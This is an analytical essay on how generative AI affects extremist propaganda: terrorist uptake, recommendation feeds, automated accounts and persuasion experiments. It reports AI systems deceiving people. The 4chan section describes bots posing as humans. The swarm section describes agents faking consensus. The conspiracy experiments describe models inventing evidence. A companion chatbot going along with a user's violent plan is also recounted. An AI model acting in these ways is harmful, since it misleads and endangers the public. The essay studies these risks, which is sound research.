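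An account's follower count is also a poor guide to how much it depends on AI. After Germany's interior ministry banned the Islamist group Muslim Interaktiv in November 2025, new Islamist profiles appeared on Instagram. One posts mostly animated videos, some several minutes long, with heroic figures and dramatic music, and has just over 1,600 followers. A conspiracist account that uses AI images among other things, mainly to promote the belief that aircraft spray poison on the population, has more than 410,000.

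### Why uptake was slower than forecast

When Wells reviewed the evidence in September 2025, he found mostly scattered experiments with generative AI, although governments had been warning for three years that it could greatly strengthen terrorists. In an earlier study, *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat* (2024), he had also found relatively few signs of misuse, which he thought unsurprising because the tools were so new. By 2025 their newness explained less. Supporters of Islamic State's Khurasan branch had released news bulletins with synthetic presenters in the spring of 2024, but such bulletins had not become routine. Most of the jihadist material came from supporters rather than official outlets, and al-Qaeda had produced only isolated examples. Wells saw little evidence that extremist material had surged overall or that AI-made propaganda appealed more to its audience. A month later,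 in *Malicious Use of AI and the Race to Respond*, Blasiak (2025) saw growing use of AI for translation and images but still considered most uses exploratory.

To work out why terrorists had been slower to adopt AI tools, Wells compared them with organised criminals, who were already using deepfakes for fraud, making false identity documents, and selling one another chatbots without safeguards. Many of the tools are free and easy to use, which counts against the explanation that terrorists lack skills or money. Long-established criminal hierarchies also adopted them quickly, which counts against the explanation that terrorist leaders are too old or too hierarchical to see their value. Wells also thinks it unlikely that counter-measures are the reason, since platforms would have to be blocking most AI-made terrorist content while letting through so much other terrorist content.

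His argument about counter-measures considers only the platforms and overlooks AI companies' safeguards, which affect only AI-made material. A propagandist whose request the model refuses can still reuse an old poster or draw a new one, so refusals could hold down the AI-made share without reducing the total. Baele and Brace observed that early AI propaganda flattered the in-group more than it attacked others, which suggests that refusals did have some such effect.

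Wells is left with two explanations, small benefits and ideology. A fraudster can make money the same day from one convincing fake voice, while a propagandist gets only another poster. Wells suggests that groups in the countries worst affected by terrorism may find their present methods good enough.

Baele and Brace had predicted that groups would hold back from using AI for fear of losing legitimacy and looking inauthentic. They also expected quality to fall when groups produced in bulk and checked less, though they thought better models would soon fix this. The behaviour of Islamic State supporters fits the prediction about legitimacy well. Broekaert and Clarke report that one supporter circulated a bulletin about the March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall, presented by a synthetic newsreader. Other supporters argued about whether they could justify using tools trained on unbelievers'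 data. In later bulletins the makers blurred the newsreader's face, apparently to respect the ban on creating likenesses of living beings.

A year later the Khurasan branch tried to settle the matter by ruling, in the June 2025 issue of its magazine, that using AI was a personal duty for every Muslim. Its media office soon withdrew the ruling as a mistake, some researchers think because other jihadist groups had ridiculed it. The rest of the article stayed up, and the next issue carried more advice about AI. Broekaert and Clarke found the advice shallow. It covered privacy at some length and propaganda only in passing, and it suggested asking a chatbot for ideas for a religiously acceptable business, such as modest fashion. A detection tool classed one passage urging readers to take up AI as entirely AI-written.

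The most explicit official encouragement on record was clumsy, and the group retracted the boldest part of it. The younger supporters in ISD's study were ignoring official guidance anyway.

Ideology does not neatly explain the difference between movements, however. Wells found AI propaganda more widespread on the far right, although research cited by Broekaert and Clarke gives reason to expect jihadists to adopt AI first. That research found that Salafi-jihadists treat technology as morally neutral, whoever invents it, while racist extremists distrust technology companies and prefer to build their own tools. The jihadists' ban on depicting living beings may partly explain the difference, since pictures of people are among the things image generators do best.

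Slow early progress may also be a poor guide to what comes next. Broekaert and Clarke describe a typical pattern in which a group's first attempts with a technology fail, the group improves as commercial versions get better, and effective use then rises sharply until the authorities respond. Islamic State's car bombs improved through this kind of trial and error, then got worse towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the engineers who knew how to build them had died. Media work with AI should be less vulnerable to such losses, because much of the skill is in the software. Even so, Broekaert and Clarke expect AI to make likely threats such as propaganda only moderately more severe, with small savings that add up over time.

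Wells expected more extremists to use chatbots for their cause as they got used to them at school or at work. Terrorists had been slow to adopt cryptocurrencies partly because the general public was slow too, whereas hundreds of millions of people were already using generative AI. He expected AI to turn up in more prosecutions as a result, but warned that this could reflect everyday habits rather than deliberate innovation by terrorist groups.

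The evidence from 2026 suggests that extremists are using AI more widely, but that it has not transformed what they do. Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, reports that jihadists, neo-Nazis and nihilists are increasingly adopting AI for propaganda, translation and planning attacks, but that cybercriminals still cause the most sophisticated and scalable harms. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to lower the barriers to propaganda and recruitment rather than bring overnight change. The strongest evidence that an established group has adopted AI concerns fighting more than publicity. According to Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, the jihadist group Boko Haram has built AI into its combat and daily operations. The group is based in north-eastern Nigeria, one of the places where, according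 to Wells, armed groups had the least reason to change their methods.

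## How do recommendation feeds and automated accounts spread it?

Most makers of AI-generated extremist material are little known, so they depend on platforms to find them viewers. A recommendation feed can find viewers even for an unknown maker's first video. Automated accounts can make the video look popular, and language models now let those accounts write varied posts and hold conversations. But feeds stop recommending most new posts after showing them to a small number of users, and there is little evidence so far of large networks of AI-run accounts promoting extremist material.

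### How a new post finds viewers

Platforms have almost no information about a new post from an unknown account, so they test it on an audience. Instagram's *Helping creators of all sizes break through* describes how this works for reels, the platform's short videos. Instagram shows a new reel to followers and to a small audience of other people its software predicts will enjoy it. It then shows the reels that do best with that audience to a slightly wider one, the best of those to a wider one still, and so on. The software measures success by signals such as how long people watch and whether they like, share or comment.

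TikTok also uses other people's behaviour to predict what a user will like. If two users have enjoyed the same videos, another video that one of them watches to the end may become a candidate for the other's feed.

Researchers who simulate short-video platforms have to guess how many users see a video at each stage. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) starts each video with about 100 impressions (one impression is one showing to one user). Videos that hold people's attention get about 500, and the simulation promotes them widely only if most viewers finish them and react quickly.

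The results of trials this small depend a lot on chance. If 30 per cent of all users would finish a video, the share who finish it in a trial with 100 viewers will usually fall between 21 and 39 per cent, so the trial can make the video look better or worse than it is.

Platforms have commercial reasons to give newcomers these trials, since they need fresh material. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024) describes a live experiment with a new way of choosing which little-seen videos to try out. It reports that viewers became more likely to watch such videos to the end, and that the videos with the fewest impressions gained the most exposure. An Islamic State supporter with no followers benefits from this as much as any other newcomer, unless the platform recognises and removes the material.

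Engagement signals also reveal little about why people react. If someone watches a racist video to the end in disbelief and then writes a furious comment, both actions make the software more likely to show the video to others.

### Why bulk production suits a feed

A maker cannot tell in advance which post will pass the platform's trials, and a failed post wastes only the effort of making it. If one post in a thousand takes off, someone who makes ten has about a 1 per cent chance of at least one success, while someone who makes a thousand has a 63 per cent chance. One success is enough because the platform then keeps widening the post's audience without further work from the maker.

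Generative tools make those thousand attempts practical. In *After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, 2026), Zou describes a professional team that used to need five days to make a five-minute animated science video. With a language model writing programs that draw the frames, the team can make three to five a day if he checks each one, or twenty if he stops checking for quality.

But everyone else has the same tools, and viewers have no more time than before. If a platform can spare a million trial viewings a day, each of 10,000 new posts can get 100, but each of 100,000 new posts can get only ten. With ten viewers, a video that 30 per cent of people would finish could score 10 per cent or 60 per cent by chance. The platform could keep the trials at 100 viewers, but users would spend ten times as long watching untested material.

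Zou and Xu built a simplified model of this problem in which videos go through three rounds of trials and 5 per cent of new videos are initially good. When they tripled the number of new videos by adding mediocre ones, almost all the videos in the final round were still good. At ten times the original number, only about 12 per cent were good, and at a hundred times, about 0.1 per cent. They chose the parameters for illustration, and when they changed one at a time, the point where good videos became a minority ranged from about three to forty times the original number.

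This makes poor extremist material more likely to pass a noisy trial, but that material must compete with a flood of easily made videos about everything else. Zou and Xu also expect that platforms under pressure will protect established accounts that attract advertisers, which would make it harder for unknown accounts to reach an audience. Amazon took a blunter step in 2023, limiting each account on its self-publishing service to three new books a day.

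### What audits of feeds have found

Researchers usually test feeds from the outside with sock puppets, programs that pretend to be users. A sock puppet watches, likes or searches according to a script and records what the platform recommends next. *AutoLike* (2025), which presents a more flexible tool for TikTok, summarises an influential YouTube study by Ribeiro and colleagues. They started from a few known radical channels and repeatedly added related ones found through keyword searches and YouTube's recommendations. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter before it became X, their work mapped routes from pseudo-intellectual channels to the alt-right, a white nationalist movement. Mapping these routes doesn't show how many viewers follow them.

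*Rabble-Rousers* also describes two audits of Twitter's ranked feed. Bandy and Diakopoulos (2021) used sock puppets that imitated members of different communities, and found that the feed showed them more posts from niche partisan accounts and fewer from bipartisan sources. An audit published in 2025 found a small but consistent tilt towards right-leaning authors. Neither result is specifically about extremism, because most partisan and right-leaning accounts are not extremist.

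Very little user activity can affect TikTok's feed, as ISD found with its five jihadist videos. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) cites research in which just lingering on a problematic video could draw a user towards harmful or radicalising ones. It also cites a check on the reasons TikTok gives users for its recommendations. Many of the reasons were generic, and some referred to things the user had never done, such as commenting on a similar video.

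Srba (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, notes that some studies found recommendations pushing users further towards one stance, while others found them quickly moving users to mainstream subjects, which are often more popular. Srba's audit uses simulated users to track drift, the gradual change in the proportion of each kind of video in the feed. This is a better test than a single snapshot because a feed might show a burst of extreme videos and then stop.

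Audits of recommendation feeds are likely to produce conflicting results because the feeds keep changing. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings did not stay valid for long. It also reported that nobody had audited Instagram or YouTube Shorts, so much of what researchers know about short-video feeds comes from studies of TikTok.

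X released the code for its feed in January 2026. PPC Land reported that the feed combines posts from accounts a user follows with others that machine learning selects from the whole platform. Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, notes in *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* that earlier versions openly contained a preference for posts by Elon Musk, the platform's owner. In the new version, a trained model ranks the posts, so any bias lies in the model's parameters and is not visible in the code. The institute argues that the model favours right-wing extremist content because such content provokes many reactions. That is plausible, but only an audit of the running system could measure it.

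A sock puppet that watches only extremist videos shows what the feed recommends to someone already interested in them, which most users are not. To learn how much extremist material ordinary people see, researchers need records donated by real users. At least one study of TikTok has combined such records with sock puppets.

### What automated accounts add

In 2014, Islamic State's supporters targeted Twitter's search results and trending list. On a recommendation feed, the more valuable target is the early stage, when a post is tested on a small audience. Fifty fake likes could affect how widely a video spreads if only a hundred people have seen it, unless the platform recognises and discounts them, but they make no difference to a video with a million views. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes the older form of manipulation as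 using repeated posts and inflated engagement to trigger the ranking software. Private sellers offer such services cheaply, from extra followers to whole influence campaigns. Platforms have mixed motives for stopping them, because fake accounts also raise the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

Automated accounts can also reply to other people's posts. A dozen hostile replies under a news report about immigration reach its readers without a recommendation feed having to promote them, and they may make a fringe opinion look common. After a platform deletes a video, software with a saved copy can upload it again from another account within seconds. However, the new account usually starts without followers, so the video has to gain viewers again.

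Older bots were easy to spot because they repeated identical messages, and a simple script could not sustain an argument with someone who replied. A language model can word every message differently and respond to what the other person has just written. This makes a small group of operators look like a crowd of separate people, each with their own opinions and way of talking.

### The 4chan experiment

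In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, ran bots on the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an extremist, anonymous board where racism, antisemitism and conspiracy theories are routine. He built them by fine-tuning GPT-J, a language model that anyone could download, on 134.5 million posts from the board. The Gradient (2022) reports that the bots posed as people and wrote more than 30,000 posts there over a few days.

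According to The Next Web, which quotes Kilcher's own video, the first bot posted with a Seychelles flag beside its messages and quickly wrote thousands. Some users suspected a bot, while others suspected undercover government officials. The best clue that it was a bot was its large number of blank replies, because people on the board who post without text usually attach a picture, which the bot could not do. Kilcher switched it off after 48 hours.

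Nine more bots had been running for the previous 24 hours, and most users had not noticed them. Together the bots had written about 15,000 posts, more than a tenth of everything on the board that day. Kilcher adjusted them and ran them for one more day, which brought the total to over 30,000 posts in 7,000 discussions.

Baele's handbook chapter treats the case as evidence that the posts were highly credible and that people went on chatting obliviously. The reports closest to the events support only part of this. Many users identified the first bot within two days, though from its habits rather than its opinions. Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, adds that users of the anonymous board had to do some sleuthing to tell the bots from suspected government infiltrators. The nine bots that escaped notice are better evidence of credibility. Kilcher himself described the statements of the Seychelles-flagged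 bot as somewhat incoherent.

Later summaries often get the model or its developer wrong. Baele's chapter says that Kilcher used GPT-3, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 259* attributes GPT-J to OpenAI. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank* warned readers at the time not to confuse GPT-J with GPT-3. The difference matters because OpenAI controlled access to GPT-3 and could have cut Kilcher off, as a critic cited by Vee pointed out, whereas nobody could take back a copy of GPT-J.

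Kilcher also published his fine-tuned model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In *Decision to Post*, KCramer, a critic on the site, reported trying the model on four harmless tweets and getting offensive or conspiratorial replies to three. Hugging Face's chief executive called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". People had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times before the site disabled access.

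The experiment showed that one person could supply a tenth of a busy forum's daily posts. It is weaker evidence about large platforms, because 4chan let anyone post without an account and had no recommendation feed to limit which posts people saw. Even so, 4chan eventually blocked Kilcher. Nobody counted how many people read the 30,000 posts, but his video about them soon had 143,000 views.

### The argument about "AI swarms"

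Kilcher's bots did not plan together or learn from their readers' reactions, but Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argued in 2025 that the next generation would. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, with lasting identities and memories. The agents pursue a common aim while varying their tone, adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human supervision and can work on several platforms.

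They warn that a swarm could create a false appearance of consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and they give more weight to voices that seem independent. A swarm could place the same message in many communities, in the style of each, and test thousands of variants to find which ones work. They expect these harms to depend on how platforms rank posts and check accounts.

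*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a follow-up paper by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), distinguishes observed threats from feared ones. In October 2026 it found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. It divides AI-assisted campaigns into four levels, which the table compares with the evidence.

| Level | What happens | Evidence by October 2026 |
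| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-assisted content | People use models to write, translate or vary messages | Well documented, including in a state-backed campaign |
| Coordinated personas | Several invented identities post aligned messages, mostly under human direction | Documented examples, such as an AI-assisted pro-government network on X in Rwanda |
| Adaptive campaign | Agents change messages or targets as people respond, with less supervision | Separate components work in experiments; no clear case at scale |
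| Goal-revising swarm | Agents also change the campaign's intermediate aims and reassign tasks | Speculative |

Small open-weight models on ordinary computers can produce short political messages in the voice of an invented person, though nobody has established what a complete campaign would cost. The 2025 paper also cites a pro-Kremlin network that copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people read. The network seems to be aimed at the programs that collect text for training language models.

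The follow-up paper predicts that mixed operations will come first, with a model drafting and translating while people supply established accounts, local knowledge and judgment. This also seems the most likely form for extremists, whose movements already have volunteers with real accounts. However, all the documented cases come from political influence campaigns, several of them backed by governments, and extremist groups have been slower to adopt much simpler tools.

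### Southport, July 2024

After the Southport murders, AI-made images and suspected bots appeared together. An anti-immigration account on X posted the picture of men with knives outside Parliament, which received roughly 900,000 views. CREST describes two further examples. An anti-immigration Facebook group advertised a rally in Middlesbrough with an AI image of a large crowd at the town's war memorial. On TikTok, a new account that had posted nothing before the attack shared AI-generated protest posters, which quickly reached 57,000 views.

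Tech Against Terrorism traced the TikTok account and, according to CREST, linked the spread of its posters to networks of bots acting together. So many views on a new account are suspicious, but a feed that tries out strangers' posts can produce them without bots, especially when millions of people are looking for news of one event. An investigator would need to know which accounts watched and shared the posters in the first hours, and whether they behaved alike, to tell the two explanations apart. CREST's summary doesn't include this data, so coordinated amplification is a credible finding by a specialist organisation but not an established fact.

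The picture on X had about sixteen times as many views as the posters, and CREST does not link it to bots. People can also spread real footage quickly. On VOX-Pol's blog in July 2026, Mischa Gerrard described how a video of a knife attack in north Belfast spread across X within hours as activists, influencers and political commentators shared it, and demonstrations followed.

### Why a thousand more items may add few views

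Activity and attention in extremist networks are extremely unequal. In *Power-Law Online Terrorism and Extremism*, Baele (2025) counted posts on the incel forum Incels.net. The most active member had posted 15,325 times and the next 11,547 times, while 598 members had posted once and 324 twice. The top member had written about twelve times as many posts as those 922 people combined.

Influence is similarly uneven. Baele mapped 11,643 far-right Telegram channels in Germany and counted the links each received from others. The top three had 300, 274 and 269 incoming links, while more than a third of the channels had only one or two. Links are an imperfect measure of readership. Baele presents the figures as typical of many extremist networks but does not claim that they fit an exact mathematical law.

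He suggests that prominent channels keep growing because newcomers are more likely to find and follow them. Some extremists use fake followers to make a channel prominent enough for this to begin. Views on ordinary platforms are concentrated too, as *Shorter Is Different* (2024) found on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service. Exposure to propaganda is also concentrated, and Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite research on Russia's covert Twitter campaign in 2016, in which 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content.

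Invented figures can illustrate what this means for bulk production. Suppose a platform shows every post to 100 people, then shows posts that pass each trial to 500 more, then 2,500 more, and finally 50,000 more. Weak posts have a 2 per cent chance of passing each trial, and strong ones have a 30 per cent chance.

| | 1,000 weak posts | 60 strong posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Views in the first trial | 100,000 | 6,000 |
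| Expected views in the second | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Expected views in the third | 1,000 | 13,500 |
| Expected views in the final stage | 400 | 81,000 |
| Expected total | 111,400 | 109,500 |
| Chance that at least one post reaches the final stage | 0.8 per cent | 81 per cent |

Together, the thousand weak posts get about an eighth as many views as the one Southport picture. Nine-tenths of the weak posts' views come from their first trials, which nearly all of them fail. If the platform also shortens its trials because so many new posts are arriving, the total falls further.

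Posts aimed at existing supporters face a different limit, which is how much those supporters watch. If a channel's 2,000 followers each watch 50 clips a day, they provide 100,000 daily views, whether they have 500 clips to choose from or 1,500. The extra 1,000 clips mostly take views from the other 500.

The result depends heavily on post quality. If weak posts had a 10 per cent chance of passing each trial instead of 2 per cent, one in a thousand would reach the final stage, and a thousand of them would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Making each post five times as likely to pass a trial multiplies its chance of passing all three by 125, while making five times as many posts raises the chance of a hit only about fivefold when that chance is small. Better models may therefore help extremists more by making each post a little more watchable than by letting them make more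 posts.

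## Does more material persuade or radicalise more people?

More extremist material probably wins over some extra people, but nobody has measured how many. AI systems can change opinions on ordinary political questions, and in long written conversations they now do this better than expert human persuaders. Most of the change fades within months, and the main experiments did not test whether AI can also change support for violence. Much of the disagreement about extremist material is over how many people will pay attention to it.

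### The case for alarm

Generative tools have already made it easier to produce extremist material in large volumes and many languages, and chatbots may remove the limit set by recruiters' time. A human recruiter can hold only a few serious conversations a day, while a chatbot can hold thousands at once and tailor each one to the person's grievances. *Countering terrorist propaganda in the age of AI* (Cosgrove, Livermore and colleagues, 2026), a brief for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes how a group could use chatbots for the early conversations and human recruiters only for the final vetting.

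They also worry that AI could further shorten the time between recruitment and action, which they argue has already shortened over the past 25 years as work that once needed physical contact moved to encrypted chats and online instructions. They write that until a few years ago people had to seek out terrorist propaganda, whereas now it can easily reach them. That overstates the change, since Islamic State's supporters were already pushing their material into Twitter's trending list in 2014.

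More material could also influence people through repetition. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, point out that a propagandist can now generate many articles that make the same point in different words, which readers may take for the views of separate people. An experiment in which each person reads only one article on a subject cannot detect that effect.

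Baele quotes researchers who expect chatbots to "play a dominant role in online radicalization" as they become better at responding to emotion. He also cites Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police stopped at Windsor Castle at Christmas 2021 with a crossbow he intended to use to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Chail had discussed the plan with a Replika companion chatbot that he treated as a girlfriend. Its developers had designed it to go along with its users, though they had not meant it to promote violence. Because Chail already had a plan to discuss, his case is better evidence that a chatbot can encourage someone than that it can radicalise them.

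Encouragement alone may cause harm. Cosgrove and colleagues accept that radicalisation does not lead directly to violence, and that people often need encouragement from someone else to join a group and act for it. If software can provide that encouragement, an isolated sympathiser no longer needs to find a recruiter.

### The case for doubt

In their May 2026 CTC Sentinel article, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin doubt that software can radicalise people. They describe radicalisation as a social process that varies with the person and the circumstances. Technology can expose susceptible people to extremist ideas, but they think it rarely radicalises them by itself. They consider a radicalising chatbot conceivable, but think nobody has yet shown how to automate such a messy process.

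Glazzard and his colleagues also argue that audiences resist messages, which they think explains why fears of mass persuasion through targeted advertising proved so exaggerated. An old theory of communication, the "magic bullet", held that a message enters the mind and takes effect. Researchers have largely abandoned it because people ignore most of what they see and interpret the rest through their existing beliefs and the reactions of people they know.

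Limited attention also makes it harder for additional material to persuade more people. The economist Herbert Simon observed in 1971 that when information is abundant, attention becomes scarce. Generative tools let everyone produce far more information, including advertisers and people trying to counter extremism. Anyone who wants extremist material can already find more than they could ever watch, so another thousand videos do not fill a shortage.

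Glazzard and his colleagues found no evidence that terrorists had used AI to aim propaganda at particular susceptible people, despite predictions that they would. They compare the present alarm with earlier ones, such as President Obama's warning in 2009 that al-Qaeda might launch a cyber attack. Nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyber attack to a terrorist organisation. Meanwhile, terrorists killed people with knives and vehicles and used social media to broadcast the attacks.

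That comparison is less reassuring for propaganda than for weapons. Glazzard and his colleagues themselves note that terrorists took up newspapers, television and social media early, because terrorism is a form of communication. Writing about politics in general in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues expect most people to go on reading little political news, and lasting changes in public opinion to remain difficult. But they expect AI to make a bigger difference to groups that previously lacked the means to produce much, and a small extremist outlet is such a group.

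### Reading an article

Goldstein and colleagues tested a traditional form of propaganda, an article that someone reads once. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults, using six real articles from covert campaigns, probably run by Iran or Russia, and articles that GPT-3 wrote on the same subjects. Each person gave an opinion on two of the subjects after reading an article about each, and on the other four without reading anything.

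Among people who read no article, 24.4 per cent agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 43.5 per cent of those who read a GPT-3 article and 47.4 per cent of those who read the original propaganda. After a person removed the two of 18 GPT-3 articles that did not make the intended point, the difference between the GPT-3 and original articles was no longer statistically significant. GPT-3 is now an old model, so the result is best read as a minimum for AI-written articles.

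The size of the effect is partly due to the topics. One article claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border, and another claimed that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. Many readers had probably never thought about these claims, and they answered straight after reading. Changing someone's mind about whether a minority deserves to live in the country is likely to be much harder.

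The experiment also guaranteed each article a reader, which real propagandists cannot do. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, found that after adopting AI, the Russian-backed website published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period beforehand, without becoming less persuasive. That would mean 2.4 times as much persuasion only if its readership grew in proportion.

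### Talking with a machine

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that talking with a language model changed people's political opinions more than reading a message it had written. In the study, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, before and after talking with one of 19 models. The researchers had instructed the models to argue for a particular side on one of 707 issues. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 10 points compared with a control group, while a 200-word message by the same model moved them by about 7.

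Some of the results support the sceptics. Giving the models personal information, such as a participant's initial view or politics, added less than half a point on average, so fears about targeted messages look exaggerated. After a month, 36 to 42 per cent of a conversation's effect remained. But extra training for persuasion raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial model from 2024. This supports the alarmed side, because a group would not need a leading company's cooperation to run a persuasive chatbot.

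By 2026 the best models were more persuasive than the best humans available. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human competitors included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional charity canvassers and champion debaters, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It also raised more real money for Save the Children than canvassers whose firm had collected for that charity for years.

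The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Replies under videos and posts in busy forums are short, so an extremist bot there may have no advantage over a person except that it can post without rest.

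The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the same issues again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations, such as those with a companion chatbot that someone uses every day, would sustain the effect.

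### Conspiracy theories and violent beliefs

Experiments on conspiracy theories come closest to testing extremist belief, because many extremist movements blame a hidden enemy for the world's troubles. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model that argued for or against it.

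A commercial model that argued for the theories raised belief by 11.9 points with its normal safeguards and by 13.6 points without them. Arguing against the theories lowered belief by a similar amount. Three of four newer models raised belief by 16 to 23 points when allowed to invent evidence. The fourth usually refused or argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points. When the researchers told the original model to use only accurate claims, its effect dropped to under 5 points. Some participants' belief still rose, because carefully selected facts can mislead.

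At the end, a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief in them then fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. The correction was ethically necessary, but it means the study cannot show how long the beliefs would have lasted without one, which real propagandists would not provide.

People were also far more cautious in public than in private. Costello and colleagues asked some participants to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would share it. Arguments against a theory made people much less willing to share posts supporting it, while arguments in favour made them only slightly more willing or had no effect. The posts were hypothetical, but the result suggests that persuading people of a theory in private may not lead many of them to promote it publicly.

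None of these experiments measured support for violence, and their design makes it hard to infer how AI persuasion would affect it. Participants had volunteered for paid surveys, and those in the conspiracy study were initially undecided. They risked little by agreeing with a new policy or doubting the official account of a plane crash, whereas people who join a violent movement can lose their family, job and freedom. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI's persuasive effects on attitudes and on actions were uncorrelated, so a large change of opinion does not guarantee any change in behaviour.

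### What extremists' histories show

Attackers have often consumed propaganda beforehand. Cosgrove and colleagues cite recent plots and attacks in the United States by men who had interacted with Islamic State material, including the New Orleans attack on New Year's Day 2025. They also report that exposure to propaganda justifying violence closely predicts whether someone adopts extreme beliefs.

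Knowing that an attacker watched propaganda tells us little about how persuasive it is. Suppose a million people see violent extremist videos and ten of them later plan attacks. All ten have watched propaganda, but they are only one in 100,000 of the viewers. People who already sympathise with a movement also look for its material, so viewing can be a result of radicalisation as well as a cause.

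Research on convicted offenders suggests that online and offline influences usually work together. For *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (2017), Paul Gill and colleagues studied 223 convicted terrorists based in the United Kingdom and found that those who dealt with other extremists in person were more likely than the rest to have learned online as well. In a 2021 study for Britain's Ministry of Justice, Jonathan Kenyon, Jens Binder and Christopher Baker-Beall compared 235 people convicted of extremist offences in England and Wales. Professional assessors had rated those who radicalised mainly online lowest for intent and ability to commit violence. Both studies predate today's chatbots, which can imitate some of the personal contact these offenders had offline.

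Claims that the internet speeds up radicalisation are even harder to test. Glazzard and his colleagues note that researchers disagree about what radicalisation is, and so about when it begins and ends. Most studies reconstruct events afterwards from police files, court records or interviews rather than following people over time. Offenders may also have reason to blame a website, because doing so makes the crime look less like a choice.

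An experiment could avoid some of these problems, but it would have to be very large. Suppose 1 per cent of people support violence for some cause, and a video raises the figure to 1.1 per cent. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 160,000 people to watch the video and another 160,000 not to. The total is more than four times the number of participants in Hackenburg's 2025 experiments. Researchers would also have to show effective calls to violence to people who might act on them, which no responsible researcher could do.

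### A model of the disagreement

The effect of extra propaganda depends on how many people receive it and how many of those accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, applied this distinction to political campaigns. They estimated that persuading one voter would cost between $48 and $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with ordinary campaign methods, including the cost of getting people's attention. But they judged that campaigns could expand their ordinary methods much more easily, because getting large numbers of voters to talk to a chatbot is difficult.

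Their chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. A year later, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reported that seven newer models were more persuasive than such advertisements. This makes people more likely to accept the message, but it does not lead anyone to start a conversation with a chatbot.

A simple formula applies the same idea to extremist material:

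extra people affected = extra attentive exposures × effect per exposure

In the table, "affected" means coming to sympathise with the movement straight after seeing the material. All the figures are invented for illustration, on the assumption that every attentive viewing is by a different person. AI tools add a million views in both columns.

| | Sceptical assumptions | Alarmed assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
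| Views added by AI tools | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share that do not simply replace views of other extremist posts | 10 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Share of those that get real attention | 5 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Extra attentive exposures | 5,000 | 180,000 |
| Effect per attentive exposure | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Extra people affected | 5 | 1,800 |

Neither column contains an extreme assumption, yet one total is 360 times the other. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about exposure. The sceptics expect the extra posts to compete for existing supporters' limited time, while the alarmed side expects recommendation feeds to show them to strangers. Both are possible, and a platform's records could show which happens more often.

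In practice, exposure also varies more than persuasiveness. Ben Tappin, one of Hackenburg's co-authors, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that the most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content. The most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. A dull poster that a celebrity shares can therefore persuade more people than a brilliant one that reaches only the usual audience. Attention in extremist networks is very unequal, so the number of posts is an especially poor guide to their influence.

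The conversation experiments matter most for estimating the effect per exposure. If a chatbot won over one in ten of the people who talked with it at length, 18,000 conversations would match the 1,800 in the alarmed column. But conversations in the 2026 experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, and the participants were paid. Extremists would have to find 18,000 people willing to talk with their chatbot for that long unpaid, and many of those people would probably already be sympathisers.

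If people lost their new sympathies as fast as participants in the 2026 experiments lost their new opinions, about 14 per cent of the effect would remain after several months. The alarmed column's total would fall from 1,800 people to about 250, and the sceptical column's from five to fewer than one. Extremist communities may slow this loss, because a new sympathiser who joins one keeps hearing the same message from other members.

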